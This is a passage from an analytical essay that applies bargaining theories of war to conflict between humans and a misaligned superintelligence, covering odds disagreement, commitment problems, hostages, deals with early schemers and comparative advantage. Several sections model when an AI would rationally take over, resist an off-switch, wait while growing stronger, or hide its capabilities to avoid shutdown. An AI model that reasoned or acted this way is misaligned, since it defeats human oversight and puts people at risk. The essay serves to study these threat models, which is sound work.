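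In Goldstein's version of the bargaining model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the AI's chance of winning, p, is 0.999 and d is 0.001, humans would refuse any share below about 0.1%, and the AI would concede at most about 0.2%. The minimum humans would accept is slightly higher than in Fearon's version, where they might accept nothing at all because they bear the cost of war whether they win or lose. In Goldstein's version, the cost comes out of the prize, so they bear it only if they win. As p approaches 1 and d approaches 0, the share humans get from a settlement falls to zero in both versions.

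The bargaining formulas still give an answer for a superintelligence, but not an interesting one. Builders who clear an ant-hill neither fight the ants nor compensate them. Even if the ants could negotiate, they could offer only to spare the builders some inconvenience. When one side is that much more powerful, the absence of war is no evidence that the weaker side will survive.

Goldstein calls the range he studies a wide middle. His analysis would cover most of the period in which people could still affect the outcome if AIs stayed in that range for decades, but only a short period before the ant-hill case if they crossed it in a few years. Barnett would dispute that the ant-hill case ever arrives. He thinks that even very clever AIs will remain physical systems with real limits, and that powerful AIs could constrain one another as humans do now. On that view, p stays well below 1, or cA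 well above 0, and ordinary bargaining still applies.

### Hume and Gauthier on unequal strength

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described the limiting case in *Of Justice*. He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought compassion would oblige people to treat the creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could have no property: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

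This follows from Hume's account of why property and promises exist. People keep such rules because everyone gains from them, and stop keeping them where they are useless. Nobody would have invented property if nature supplied unlimited food and comfort, or if everyone cared as much about strangers as about themselves. The stronger side gains nothing by keeping the rules with the powerless creatures, because breaking them never causes it any inconvenience. In the bargaining model, p is 1 and cA is 0. Only human compassion protects the creatures, and a misaligned AI, by definition, has little or no compassion for humans.

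*Hume on Resentment* draws attention to the vocabulary in this passage. Hume writes of command and obedience, of possession and of resigning what the stronger covet, which all sound like parts of a social relationship. Yet he denies that the arrangement is a society, which he thinks requires some degree of equality. A coerced settlement with a superintelligence could look like a social relationship too. It might include a treaty, a border and a list of obligations, but the AI would have no reason to respect them once they became inconvenient.

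Hume thought that people already stood in this relation to animals, but his two human examples are less straightforward. Europeans, he wrote, had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above Native Americans as above animals, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity towards them. The stronger side could therefore behave badly because it believed it had nothing to fear, even if the weaker side had some power to resist. His other example is women, whom many nations denied property. Men acting together were strong enough to maintain this, but women could commonly break up the alliance against them by winning over individual men. People facing several AIs might similarly look for allies among them.

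Hume also thought that people would take whatever might save them after a shipwreck or in a starving, besieged city, whoever owned it, and that nobody would call this a crime. If a settlement left humans without enough to eat, they would have no more reason to respect it than the people in that city have to respect a baker's property.

In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive part of morality from bargaining. He began with factories that each save money by polluting the air, although all might be better off if they all stopped. Self-interested parties in this position have reason to make an agreement, and he proposed a rule for choosing one.

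Each party's range runs from its disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no deal, to the most it could get while everyone else still received their disagreement points. A party's concession is the fraction of this range that it gives up, and a rational bargain makes the largest concession as small as possible. In the running example, each side gives up half of its range, and humans get 30% of the prize.

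The same rule gives the weaker side very little when the parties are very unequal. Let p be 0.999, cA 0.001 and cH 0.1. Each side's range starts at its expected result from war, so the AI's runs from 0.998 to 1 and the humans' from −0.099 to 0.002. The concessions are equal when each side gives up about 2% of its range, which leaves humans with roughly 0.004% of the prize. Humans gain so much by avoiding war that giving up almost all of the 0.2% they could have received counts as a small concession. If cH were only 0.001, they would get 0.1%.

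Gauthier did not want moral rules to reward whoever could make the worst threats, so he changed the description of the starting situation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as one of two fundamental elements of the social contract. Lehning's *Right constraints?* (1990) sets out the version in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Before bargaining starts, nobody may improve their own position through dealings that leave another person worse off than if the first person were absent. A robber, for example, can't count stolen goods as his own when bargaining begins.

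If this rule applied to a superintelligence, it would rule out at least some of the threats that make p so important. How far it would protect people's land is less clear. The rule lets a party make others worse off when this is necessary to avoid being worse off than it would be if those others did not exist. An AI might argue that without humans it could have used all of the Earth's surface, so taking their fields only restored what it had lost through their presence. But without humans there would have been no AI, and it is hard to say what such a comparison should mean for something they built.

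Lehning's more basic objection is that Gauthier assigns the parties their rights before they bargain, even though his theory is supposed to derive morality from agreement. Most of the weaker side's protection comes from those assumed rights. Gauthier presents the constraint as one that rational people accept in order to cooperate for mutual benefit, and writes that morals arise from "the rational agreement of equals". A superintelligence would have that reason to accept it only if it expected to gain more from cooperating with humans than from taking what they had.

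## When the two sides disagree about who would win

So far we have assumed that both sides use the same value of p. In an online exchange with Barnett, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a war that starts because the two sides' estimates differ. In his example, an AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning, while humans think they have a 50% chance. Each side rejects any settlement worse than what it expects from fighting. Their demands add up to 149% of the prize, before subtracting the costs of war.

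### How much disagreement the costs of war can cover

Let pA be the AI's estimate of its chance of winning, and pH the humans' estimate of that same chance. The AI accepts any share of at least pA − cA, and humans will let it have up to pH + cH. Some division satisfies both only if

pA − cA ≤ pH + cH, which is the same as cA + cH ≥ pA − pH.

The two sides can reach a deal only if their combined costs of war are at least as large as the gap between their estimates of the AI's chance of winning. In Wei Dai's example, the AI's estimate (pA) is 0.99 and the humans' estimate (pH) is 0.5, so the costs must add up to at least 0.49. If each side's cost is 0.1, the AI demands at least 0.89 of the prize and humans offer at most 0.6, so there is no deal. A superintelligence might lose almost nothing by fighting. If its cost (cA) is 0.001, humans would have to expect a war to cost them at least 0.489,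 nearly half the value of the prize, before they offered enough.

| AI's estimate of p | Humans' estimate of p | Combined costs needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | none |

In the last row, each side underrates its own chance of winning, which makes agreement easier. With each side's cost of fighting at 0.1, the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.8, twice as wide as when they agree on the odds.

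Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, their estimates of who would win were much like Wei Dai's. Fearon recounts that Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to fight, and it lost the war. Russia was also worse informed than Japan, whose intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. Japan could not easily correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

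### Barnett's reply to Wei Dai

Barnett thought it plausible, meaning perhaps more than 10% likely, that human irrationality would cause a war with AIs, but he did not think this was the default outcome. He pointed out that humans are already irrational, yet the vast majority of them are not in a war zone at any given time. He saw no reason why replacing one irrational side with a rational one should make war more likely.

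Wei Dai answered that people have a lot of evidence about wars between humans to help them judge their chances, but none about wars with AIs, so their beliefs about who would win a war with AIs could be wildly wrong.

The inequality supports Wei Dai on this point, because it implies that a more rational opponent can make war more likely. Suppose p is 0.99, humans estimate it at 0.5, and each side's cost of war is 0.1. An AI that wrongly estimated p at 0.6 would accept half the prize, and humans would agree. An AI that estimated p correctly would demand at least 0.89 of the prize, and humans would refuse.

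The two also disagreed about why most people live in peace. Wei Dai thought humans would fight even more wars if they had no empathy for one another, which suggests that war is more likely with an AI that has no empathy for humans. Barnett replied that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. He suggested that greater wealth and long-distance trade may have given people more to lose from war, though he was very uncertain. If he is right, peace with AIs depends on whether they would also have much to lose, which in the model means a high cA.

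### Why the odds are hard to agree on

Two countries close to war can usually study each other's past campaigns and count each other's weapons. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war* that humans and AIs would have much less evidence of each other's strength. Researchers measure AI systems largely by test scores, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs would also have no earlier war with each other to study. They might fight mainly over information and control of the internet, and biological and chemical weapons might not work on AIs.

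AI systems are also opaque. Training produces their strategies without anyone writing them down, so developers have little insight into how a system would pursue its goals. A system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. It may also make decisions within nanoseconds, an advantage whose value in a war is hard to predict.

All this makes p hard to estimate, but uncertainty alone doesn't close the bargaining range. If neither side knew who would win and both settled on 50%, they could still make a deal. Goldstein considers this objection and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same data. Many people doubt that AIs could ever be agents with plans, and leaders who see them only as docile tools will in effect put the human chance of victory at 1. In that row of the table, a deal requires combined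 costs of 0.99.

Each side also has reason to bluff. Bluffing happens between countries too, but Goldstein thinks it may have a larger effect here because so little is known about what AIs can do.

Fearon would not count all of these as rational causes of war. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If humans and an AI drew different conclusions from the same data, at least one of them would be reasoning imperfectly. Only private information can make fully rational sides disagree, and even then each should doubt its own estimate, because it knows the other side has secrets too. Fearon cites Robert Aumann's result that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that they cannot hold different estimates while their disagreement is common knowledge.

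If an AI turned down 60% of the prize, humans should therefore ask what it knew that they didn't. But an AI that expected to lose might also turn down 60%, hoping to look strong.

### When only one side judges well

Unlike the human-level AIs Goldstein has in mind, a superintelligence would probably estimate p much better than people could, so most of the error would be human. It could still lack important facts, as the AI in *Agenda* did before its developers revealed their countermeasures.

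Correcting the humans' error would prevent the war in Wei Dai's example, but it would not get them good terms. With p at 0.99 and both costs at 0.1, the humans could keep at most 11%.

Humans can also accept a peace they would regret if they overestimate the AI's chance of winning. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning but persuades humans that it has a 99% chance. If fighting would do them harm equal to 10% of the prize's value, they would rather hand over the whole prize than fight. With accurate information, they could have kept at least 40% of it.

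Better information for one side does not always make peace more likely. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a confrontation in which each side chooses how far to escalate before giving in. The side that gives in first gets a safe payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus the value it places on winning. If disaster strikes before either gives in, both get nothing. When the two sides start out alike, learning more accurately what winning is worth to them makes peace more likely. A side that learns winning is worth little gives in sooner, and this outweighs the effect of a side holding out longer because it learns winning is worth a lot.

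When the two sides start out unequal, however, even a small improvement in one side's information can make peace less likely. A superintelligence and humanity would start out very unequal. But the result covers what each side knows about its own stakes, not about p, the probability of winning. The model also doesn't let either side propose a division.

### Showing strength without using it up

A superintelligence that wanted humans to take it seriously could show them what it can do. A harmless display, such as winning war games, may not convince people who think real wars are different, but a convincing one may hurt people. If an AI shut down a country's power grid for a day, hospital patients could die, and the government might treat the demonstration as the first attack of a war.

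A demonstration can also weaken the side that makes it. Engineers could repair the flaw that let the AI into the grid, and generals could prepare for a second attempt. Suppose p is 0.99 and both costs are 0.1, so a surprise attack is worth 0.89 to the AI. A demonstration convinces humans but lowers p to 0.9. The bargaining range then runs from 0.8 to 1, and if the two sides split the difference, the AI gets 0.9, slightly more than it expected from attacking. If the demonstration lowers p to 0.85, the same rule gives the AI only 0.85, so it would do better to keep its methods secret and attack, much as Japan did.

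### Secrets that an AI could safely disclose

Simply telling the other side how strong you are does not help, because a weak party would say the same. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little. Fearon shows that announcements that cost nothing do not change the risk of war. Costly signals, such as mobilising an army, are more convincing but can increase that risk.

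Private information can cause a war even if nobody miscalculates. Suppose humans make an AI a single offer without knowing whether it is strong or weak, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A strong AI has a 70% chance of winning and would accept 0.6 of the prize, while a weak one has a 30% chance and would accept 0.2. If humans offer 0.6, they keep 0.4 for certain. If they offer 0.2, they keep 0.8 when the AI is weak, but a strong AI fights, leaving them with an expected 0.2. The low offer is better for humans on average if they think the AI has more than a one-third chance of being weak.

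Fearon finds the same danger when the sides agree on p and one is unsure only of the other's costs. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that optimism on both sides is not a valid explanation for war. In the standard bargaining model, such optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

Proof would work better than announcements. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni explain how the possibility of proof can reveal everyone's private information, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose an AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, and the AI can prove which. If it stays silent, humans assume the average, 0.7, so an AI with a 0.9 chance proves its strength. Humans then assume that a silent AI has an average chance of 0.6, so an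 AI with a 0.7 chance proves its strength too. Humans can then conclude that any AI still silent has a chance of 0.5.

Unravelling happens only if looking stronger always helps, which may be false for an AI that humans can still switch off. If humans learned how capable it was, they might shut it down while they could, so it would have reason to look weak. Mohseni has a separate result on AIs that hide their capability.

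Proof of strength may also reveal a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army may be weak or strong, and which has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. Inspectors assessing the army would also learn where the weak point was, so the country keeps them out. If the country is strong but its rival thinks it is probably weak, the two end up at war.

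In the single-offer example, an AI that proved it was strong would get 0.6, the same as it expected from war. If proving it exposed the location of a crucial data centre, even a small loss from that exposure would make the AI prefer to hide its strength.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose disclosing secrets only to a party that has committed not to exploit them. They prove that the two sides can then always reach an efficient agreement, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Two AIs might do this by having copies of themselves inspect each other inside a sealed computer. The copies would report only what both sides had agreed to reveal, and the computer would delete its contents if either copy tried to send out more.

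This requires more transparency and stronger commitments than human institutions or current AIs can offer. A human inspector who has seen the weak point cannot forget it. Humans could send a machine that reports only p, but they would have to trust that a superintelligence had not tampered with it.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think AIs may become much better than humans at disclosure, but they give three reasons why AIs might still fight. An AI racing against rivals may not have time to design a more transparent successor. Early AIs may be able to start a war before they can inspect one another. And the only way to learn how willing a very complex opponent is to fight may be to run simulations of it that take a lot of computing power. They also warn that modest progress could make things worse. For example, if AIs became somewhat better at making credible commitments, they might make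 more threats and carry out more of them.

True information can also benefit the side that discloses it. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) contains a small game in which a cautious player judges each option by its worst possible result. The other player expects a payoff of 2 but gets 3 by truthfully committing to one of its later moves, which makes the cautious player switch options. A superintelligence could likewise choose which truths to disclose to its own advantage.

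### Humanity is not one actor

The model treats humanity as a single rational party, but humanity isn't one. Fearon sets aside wars that benefit leaders but harm their people, though he thinks such wars are very important in practice.

Dividing humanity into separate governments makes disagreement more dangerous. Suppose an AI holds out for 0.89 of what is in dispute, and each government counts its losses from fighting as 0.1. A government accepts only if it puts the AI's chance of winning at 0.79 or higher. If nine governments put it at 0.95 and a tenth government puts it at 0.5, the average is about 0.9, and a single government with that estimate would accept. But the tenth would refuse, and it could attack the AI's data centres on its own. The AI might make peace with the other nine and fight only the tenth, unless the fighting drew the others in.

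A leader may also want a war for reasons unrelated to p. Goldstein suggests that politicians could blame AIs for unemployment and attack them as a distraction, which some scholars think is why Argentina's government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Governments may also fight one another over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations to rival states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

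Divisions among humans could also help. If Barnett is right that each side in a future war would include both humans and AIs, human leaders would have AI advisers who could estimate p better than their generals. That would narrow the gap in Wei Dai's example, as long as the advisers were honest and the leaders believed them.

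## Promises that fail while one side grows stronger

Two sides can agree exactly on p, the probability that one of them would win, and still fight. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that private information cannot explain every war. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it became surer. Private information also explains long civil wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually understood each other's strength well. Powell looks instead at settlements that depend on a promise one side will later have reason to break.

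### Why the weakening side attacks

Suppose an AI and humans must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight a war this year, the winner takes both prizes, but the war destroys 0.1 of value for each side. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.9 next year, and both sides know this.

If humans attack now, they have a 70% chance of winning both prizes, so they expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, the most they can get this year is the whole prize, 1. Next year the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, so it would leave them at most 0.2. Waiting is worth at most 1.2, so they attack.

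The war leaves both sides worse off than a binding agreement would. The AI expects only 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war. If it could commit to letting humans take 0.7 of the prize each year and keeping 0.3 for itself, humans would get 1.4 in total and the AI would get 0.6. But next year the AI could expect 0.8 from fighting, more than the 0.3 it had agreed to, so humans can predict that it would break the agreement.

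Powell's general condition compares the growth in what the rising side can secure by fighting, here 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, with what the two sides would save by avoiding war now, here 0.2. If the growth is larger than the saving, no promise that the rising side would actually keep can prevent the war. If p rose only to 0.75, what the AI could secure by fighting would grow by 0.15, and humans could safely wait.

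The risk of war depends on how quickly power shifts as well as how far. Suppose there are three yearly prizes, each worth 1, and p is the AI's chance of winning a war. If p jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 after the first year, humans attack unless war costs each side at least 0.45. If p instead rises to 0.6 in the second year and 0.9 in the third, a cost of 0.15 each is enough to keep the peace, because humans can still bargain from a fairly strong position in the second year.

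Powell also considers two sides that go on dividing a prize for ever. If they are patient enough, the weakening side attacks whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If p rises by 0.6, war would have to destroy at least 37.5% of everything to hold humans back.

### Who would strike first

On this theory, humans are likely to attack first because they are the side losing power, though most people picture the AI doing so. In the two-year example, the AI would gladly give up all of this year's prize for another year of peace, and humans would still refuse. Humans could attack without bombs by shutting down the AI's data centres, and much of what they would lose is the work it was doing for them. Mohseni also allows for a declining side that acts while it still can.

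Goldstein points out in *Will AI and humanity go to war* that an AI that expects such an attack has a reason to strike first. This reason is strongest when surprise is an advantage. Suppose that whoever strikes first has a 65% chance of winning, and that each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. Each side then values a surprise attack at 55% of the prize, and they cannot both have that much. They may therefore fight even if neither is growing stronger. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise Powell's explanation, which is that a side that holds back lets its opponent strike first, and this has the same effect as a large, rapid power shift.

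Human politics can add another commitment problem. Imagine a country with a 70% chance of beating an AI in a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. The country as a whole should accept any share above 56%, and the AI would let it keep up to 76%. But its government controls 80% of the country's resources while in office and only 20% afterwards. It has a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles and a 90% chance if it wins a war. The government would therefore refuse any share below about 83%, which is more than the AI would offer, so it fights. The opposition could promise to compensate the government for making peace, but once in office it would have no reason to keep that promise.

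### How quickly AI could shift the balance

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large power shifts. First, AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Second, some abilities appear suddenly. Third, AIs can help build better AIs, so each improvement may come faster than the last.

Goldstein cites research from 2020 in which language models became predictably more accurate with each tenfold increase in data or computing power. In a 2022 study, models trained with more computing power could suddenly do tasks they could not do before.

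Neither result measures p. Better AI shifts the balance only if it helps a misaligned AI more than it helps the people defending against one, who would have AI tools too. The danger is greatest if one system pulls ahead before anyone can respond. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Levy's examples include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904, so the war with Japan that began that year may have had more than one cause. Goldstein also cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

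Goldstein notes that a rising power may be content with the existing terms if it already trades productively with the other side. This would reassure humans only if they expected the AI to keep valuing the trade after it became stronger.

### Concessions that make the other side stronger

Some bargains change p by themselves. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967, give whoever holds them a military advantage over the people below. The disputes Goldstein expects over self-improvement and off-switches are of this kind, because humans who gave way on either would be weaker in the next negotiation.

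Powell's discussion of a 1996 paper by Fearon suggests that the danger of such bargains depends on whether power shifts smoothly. In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and more territory gives a state a better chance of winning a war. If small concessions change that chance only slightly, the states never fight. The rising state demands a little at a time, and each demand is the most the other state will accept without fighting.

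Self-improvement could follow this pattern. Humans might let an AI improve slightly each year because no single step was worth a war. They would avoid fighting but could still end up with very little. An off-switch is harder to give up gradually, since it either works or it doesn't. But humans might be able to weaken it in stages, for example by requiring more and more governments to agree before anyone could use it.

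When one side's strength jumps, how large a jump it takes to cause a war depends on who makes the offers. If the AI is gaining ground and makes the offers, any jump can be enough when both sides are very patient. If humans make the offers, they keep whatever the two sides save by avoiding war, so they can lose more ground before war breaks out. In Powell's version, the jump must then be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 0.25. Goldstein also cites Fearon's result, and for this reason he thinks sudden new abilities are among the most dangerous kinds of power shift.

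### How an off-switch could provoke a takeover

A working off-switch makes humans stronger, but it also gives a misaligned AI a reason to fight. Denis Saklakov estimates how strong that reason is in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In his model, an AI earns the same reward in every time step until humans shut it down, which they do with probability s per step. The AI values a reward one step away at γ, its discount factor, times the same reward now.

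Counting in units of one step's reward, an AI that always cooperates expects

1 / (1 − γ(1 − s)).

An AI that takes over pays cA, goes without reward for one step, and then runs for ever without interruption. It expects

γ / (1 − γ) − cA.

If γ is 0.99 and s is 0.01, cooperation is worth 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − cA. The AI therefore takes over if cA is below 48.75, or about 49 steps' reward. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 gives future reward much less weight, so even with a 10% risk of shutdown per step, it would give up less than four steps' reward to take over.

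The AI's motive comes entirely from the risk of shutdown. If that risk, s, were 0.001, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up only about 8 steps' reward to take over, and if s were zero it would have no reason to take over. This is partly because takeover protects the AI from shutdown but doesn't raise its reward per step. An AI that wanted humans' land and power stations would have another motive.

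Saklakov then adds humans who know the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, the humans do better to shut it down first, so he concludes that conflict is inevitable. But his model doesn't allow for a settlement. Humans can only trust the AI or shut it down, and the AI can only cooperate or fight. Humans can't offer it a lower risk of shutdown or a share of anything in return for cooperating.

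The model also assumes that takeover always succeeds. Suppose that it succeeded half the time and that failure left the AI with nothing. An attempt would then be worth at most 49.5, so the AI would cooperate even if fighting cost nothing.

Saklakov's model leaves out growth in the AI's abilities, which he acknowledges would complicate the analysis. In the model, an AI that is going to take over does so immediately. But if its chance of success would rise from 60% to 99% within ten steps, and fighting cost nothing, waiting would be worth about 89 steps of reward, compared with about 59 for attacking now. An AI that is growing stronger can therefore have good reason to wait, and the humans facing it have reason to act quickly.

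### Giving in to a side that may ask for more

States that make coercive demands are usually much stronger than their targets, yet the demands often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains this through reputation. A state that gives in may look like an easy target, so it may reject a demand it would otherwise accept. The stronger state could ask for less or offer something in return, but *Goliath's Curse* also links military strength to information problems that make it harder to judge how much to offer.

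Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion requires a believable threat to punish refusal and a believable assurance of restraint if the target complies. Greater power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so. Their remedy is a reputation for restraint, which a new superintelligence might have had no chance to earn.

For example, suppose the AI has a 0.7 chance of winning a war (p = 0.7), war would cost each side 0.1, and the AI offers to leave humans 0.3 of the prize if they disarm. War is worth 0.2 to humans, so they do better to fight if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the AI will later take everything. If p were 0.999, even a very doubtful assurance would usually be better than war, though not for people who expected to die either way.

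### When peace costs more than war

Powell describes another commitment problem that can arise even if neither side is growing stronger. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, would drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require the country to start a war at the best available moment.

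Suppose that the two sides spend a fraction m of the prize every year on deterring each other, while a war would permanently destroy a fraction d. If both sides are patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever

d < m.

An AI that made peace with humans might have to stop them from ever building a rival AI. It might inspect every chip factory and large data centre for as long as humans existed. If this took 1% of its resources every year, a war that it was sure to win would leave it with more resources if the war permanently destroyed less than 1% of them.

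That 1% is an invented figure, and a superintelligence might police humans with far less. The burden of policing them would then be a weak reason for war, unless war would be an even smaller burden.

Humans also have reason to worry about the resources needed to maintain peace, since they would have to keep watching the AI. Both sides could save resources by disarming, but each would have to trust the other not to take advantage. Humans could make themselves easier to police by handing over their chip factories, but this would weaken them, so the AI could demand more the following year.

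### Promises that others can check

An AI that could not break its promises would solve the problem, but even an imperfect promise might prevent a war. In the two-year example, suppose the AI gives humans all of this year's prize and promises them half of next year's. If it breaks its word, humans can still get 0.2 next year if they can make the final offer. Waiting is then at least as good as war if they think the AI has at least a one-in-three chance of keeping its promise. If the AI would make the final offer instead, a broken promise leaves humans with nothing next year, so they need to think the chance is at least 60%.

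*A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes promises between two AIs that can inspect each other's decision procedures. One AI might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other will give way, and at least half otherwise. Better tools for examining an AI's inner workings could let each check what the other had committed to. But the two might still commit to demanding 50% and 70% of the same resource and end up in conflict. The model also assumes that every commitment is fully credible, which humans would doubt.

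Another possibility is an outside enforcer. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) concerns language-model agents that write contracts with one another. A contract can help when one agent must pay now and the other is supposed to deliver later. The outside authority has to know what they agreed to in order to intervene correctly.

*Freeing Thucydides* applies a similar idea to rivals for control of the future. The title refers to the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. The rivals would use AIs to negotiate an agreement, give up their military power and let AIs enforce the terms. In the essay's other possible outcome, one actor outgrows everyone else. An AI enforcer might help two governments that both trusted it, but it would do less for humans facing a superintelligence, because it would have to be powerful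 enough to restrain the superintelligence and still be trustworthy itself.

### Hostages

Rulers once secured treaties by handing over relatives as hostages. An AI might similarly leave something it valued with humans. Suppose it gives humans all of this year's prize and promises them 0.4 of next year's. Next year it could keep its word and have 0.6, or fight and expect 0.8. If it would also lose a hostage worth more than 0.2 to it by breaking the promise, it would do better to keep its word.

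Goldstein doubts that AIs will have suitable hostages. They may have no civilians, cities or territory, and an AI that has copied itself elsewhere may lose little if humans destroy one copy. Its data centres might also be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing other people.

This would also make it harder to keep a war small. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, while a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Each side holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. Human armies have limited wars by stopping at borders and rivers, sparing civilians, or not using poison gas, usually where both sides have something similar to protect. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster.

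Such a cluster would work as a hostage only while humans could still destroy it. An AI whose chance of winning had risen to 0.9 might be able to defend the cluster or do without it. An off-switch would threaten the AI itself, which is harder to replace, but in Saklakov's model the risk that humans will use the switch gives the AI its reason to fight.

### Deals with AIs that could not yet win

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes bargaining with misaligned AIs before they become dangerous. A schemer is an AI that hides its misalignment and acts strategically. An early schemer would have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Its position would also weaken, because its developers would soon replace it with a more capable AI that might have different goals. It could therefore gain by making a deal while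 it still had something to offer.

The AI could reveal its misalignment, point out security holes and stop sabotaging safety research. In return, humans would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

Suppose a later AI has a 30% chance of taking over, and help from an early AI would reduce this to 20%. Humans could promise the early AI 5% of the future and keep more on average, 76% instead of 70%. The early AI would get its 5% with a probability of 80%, or 4% on average, if it trusted humans completely. If it could otherwise expect 1%, it should accept as long as it thought humans were more than 25% likely to keep the promise.

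In these deals, the AI has to worry about whether humans will keep their promises. AIs are not legal persons, so they cannot directly use the courts to enforce a contract. Redwood Research also notes that developers train AIs on invented facts, and that by default an AI forgets a negotiation that humans remember. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that AIs are in a poor position to know what is true because humans control them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which would reduce the need for trust.

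Humans would have trouble checking the AI's promises too, especially a promise not to attempt a takeover. Redwood Research hopes that delaying payment would help by giving the AI a stake in a future that humans control. But an agreement with an early AI does not bind its successors. Such an agreement can only help humans detect misalignment in those successors, or stop them, before they become strong enough to ignore any offer.

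### What binds the AI once it is stronger

After the shift, humans can keep at most 1 − p + cA by bargaining, or 0.2 in the two-year example, whatever the AI promised when it was weak. To keep more, they need an enforcer that the AI cannot defeat, a hostage that it cannot recover, or an AI that has its own reason to keep its word.

An arrangement that relied on an enforcer or a hostage would have to keep working as the superintelligence improved. Humans and weaker AIs would have designed it, and the superintelligence could spend years looking for a flaw.

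An AI could also bind itself by changing its goals so that it valued keeping the promise for its own sake. Such a commitment might survive the shift in power, because an AI generally has reason to preserve its goals. But an AI that keeps its promises to humans when it could safely break them is already at least partly aligned. To rely on such a promise, humans would have to check that the AI's goals had really changed. Saklakov cites computer science results showing that predicting an agent's best course of action can be intractable, even for some precisely specified problems. Humans would also have to finish checking before the shift, while they could still act on a bad result.

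## Comparative advantage and the price of human labour

A superintelligence that could safely break its promises to humans might still leave them alone if it gained from their work. This is the trade argument, and it relies on a theorem that the economist David Ricardo published in 1817.

### Hot dogs and buns

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) rejects the trade argument but gives a clear example of the theorem of comparative advantage. Two invented countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both.

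| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

To make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns alone, Freedonia spends 18 hours on the hot dogs and 8 on the buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. Suppose Freedonia instead makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and they trade 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country still ends up with 30 of each but works fewer hours.

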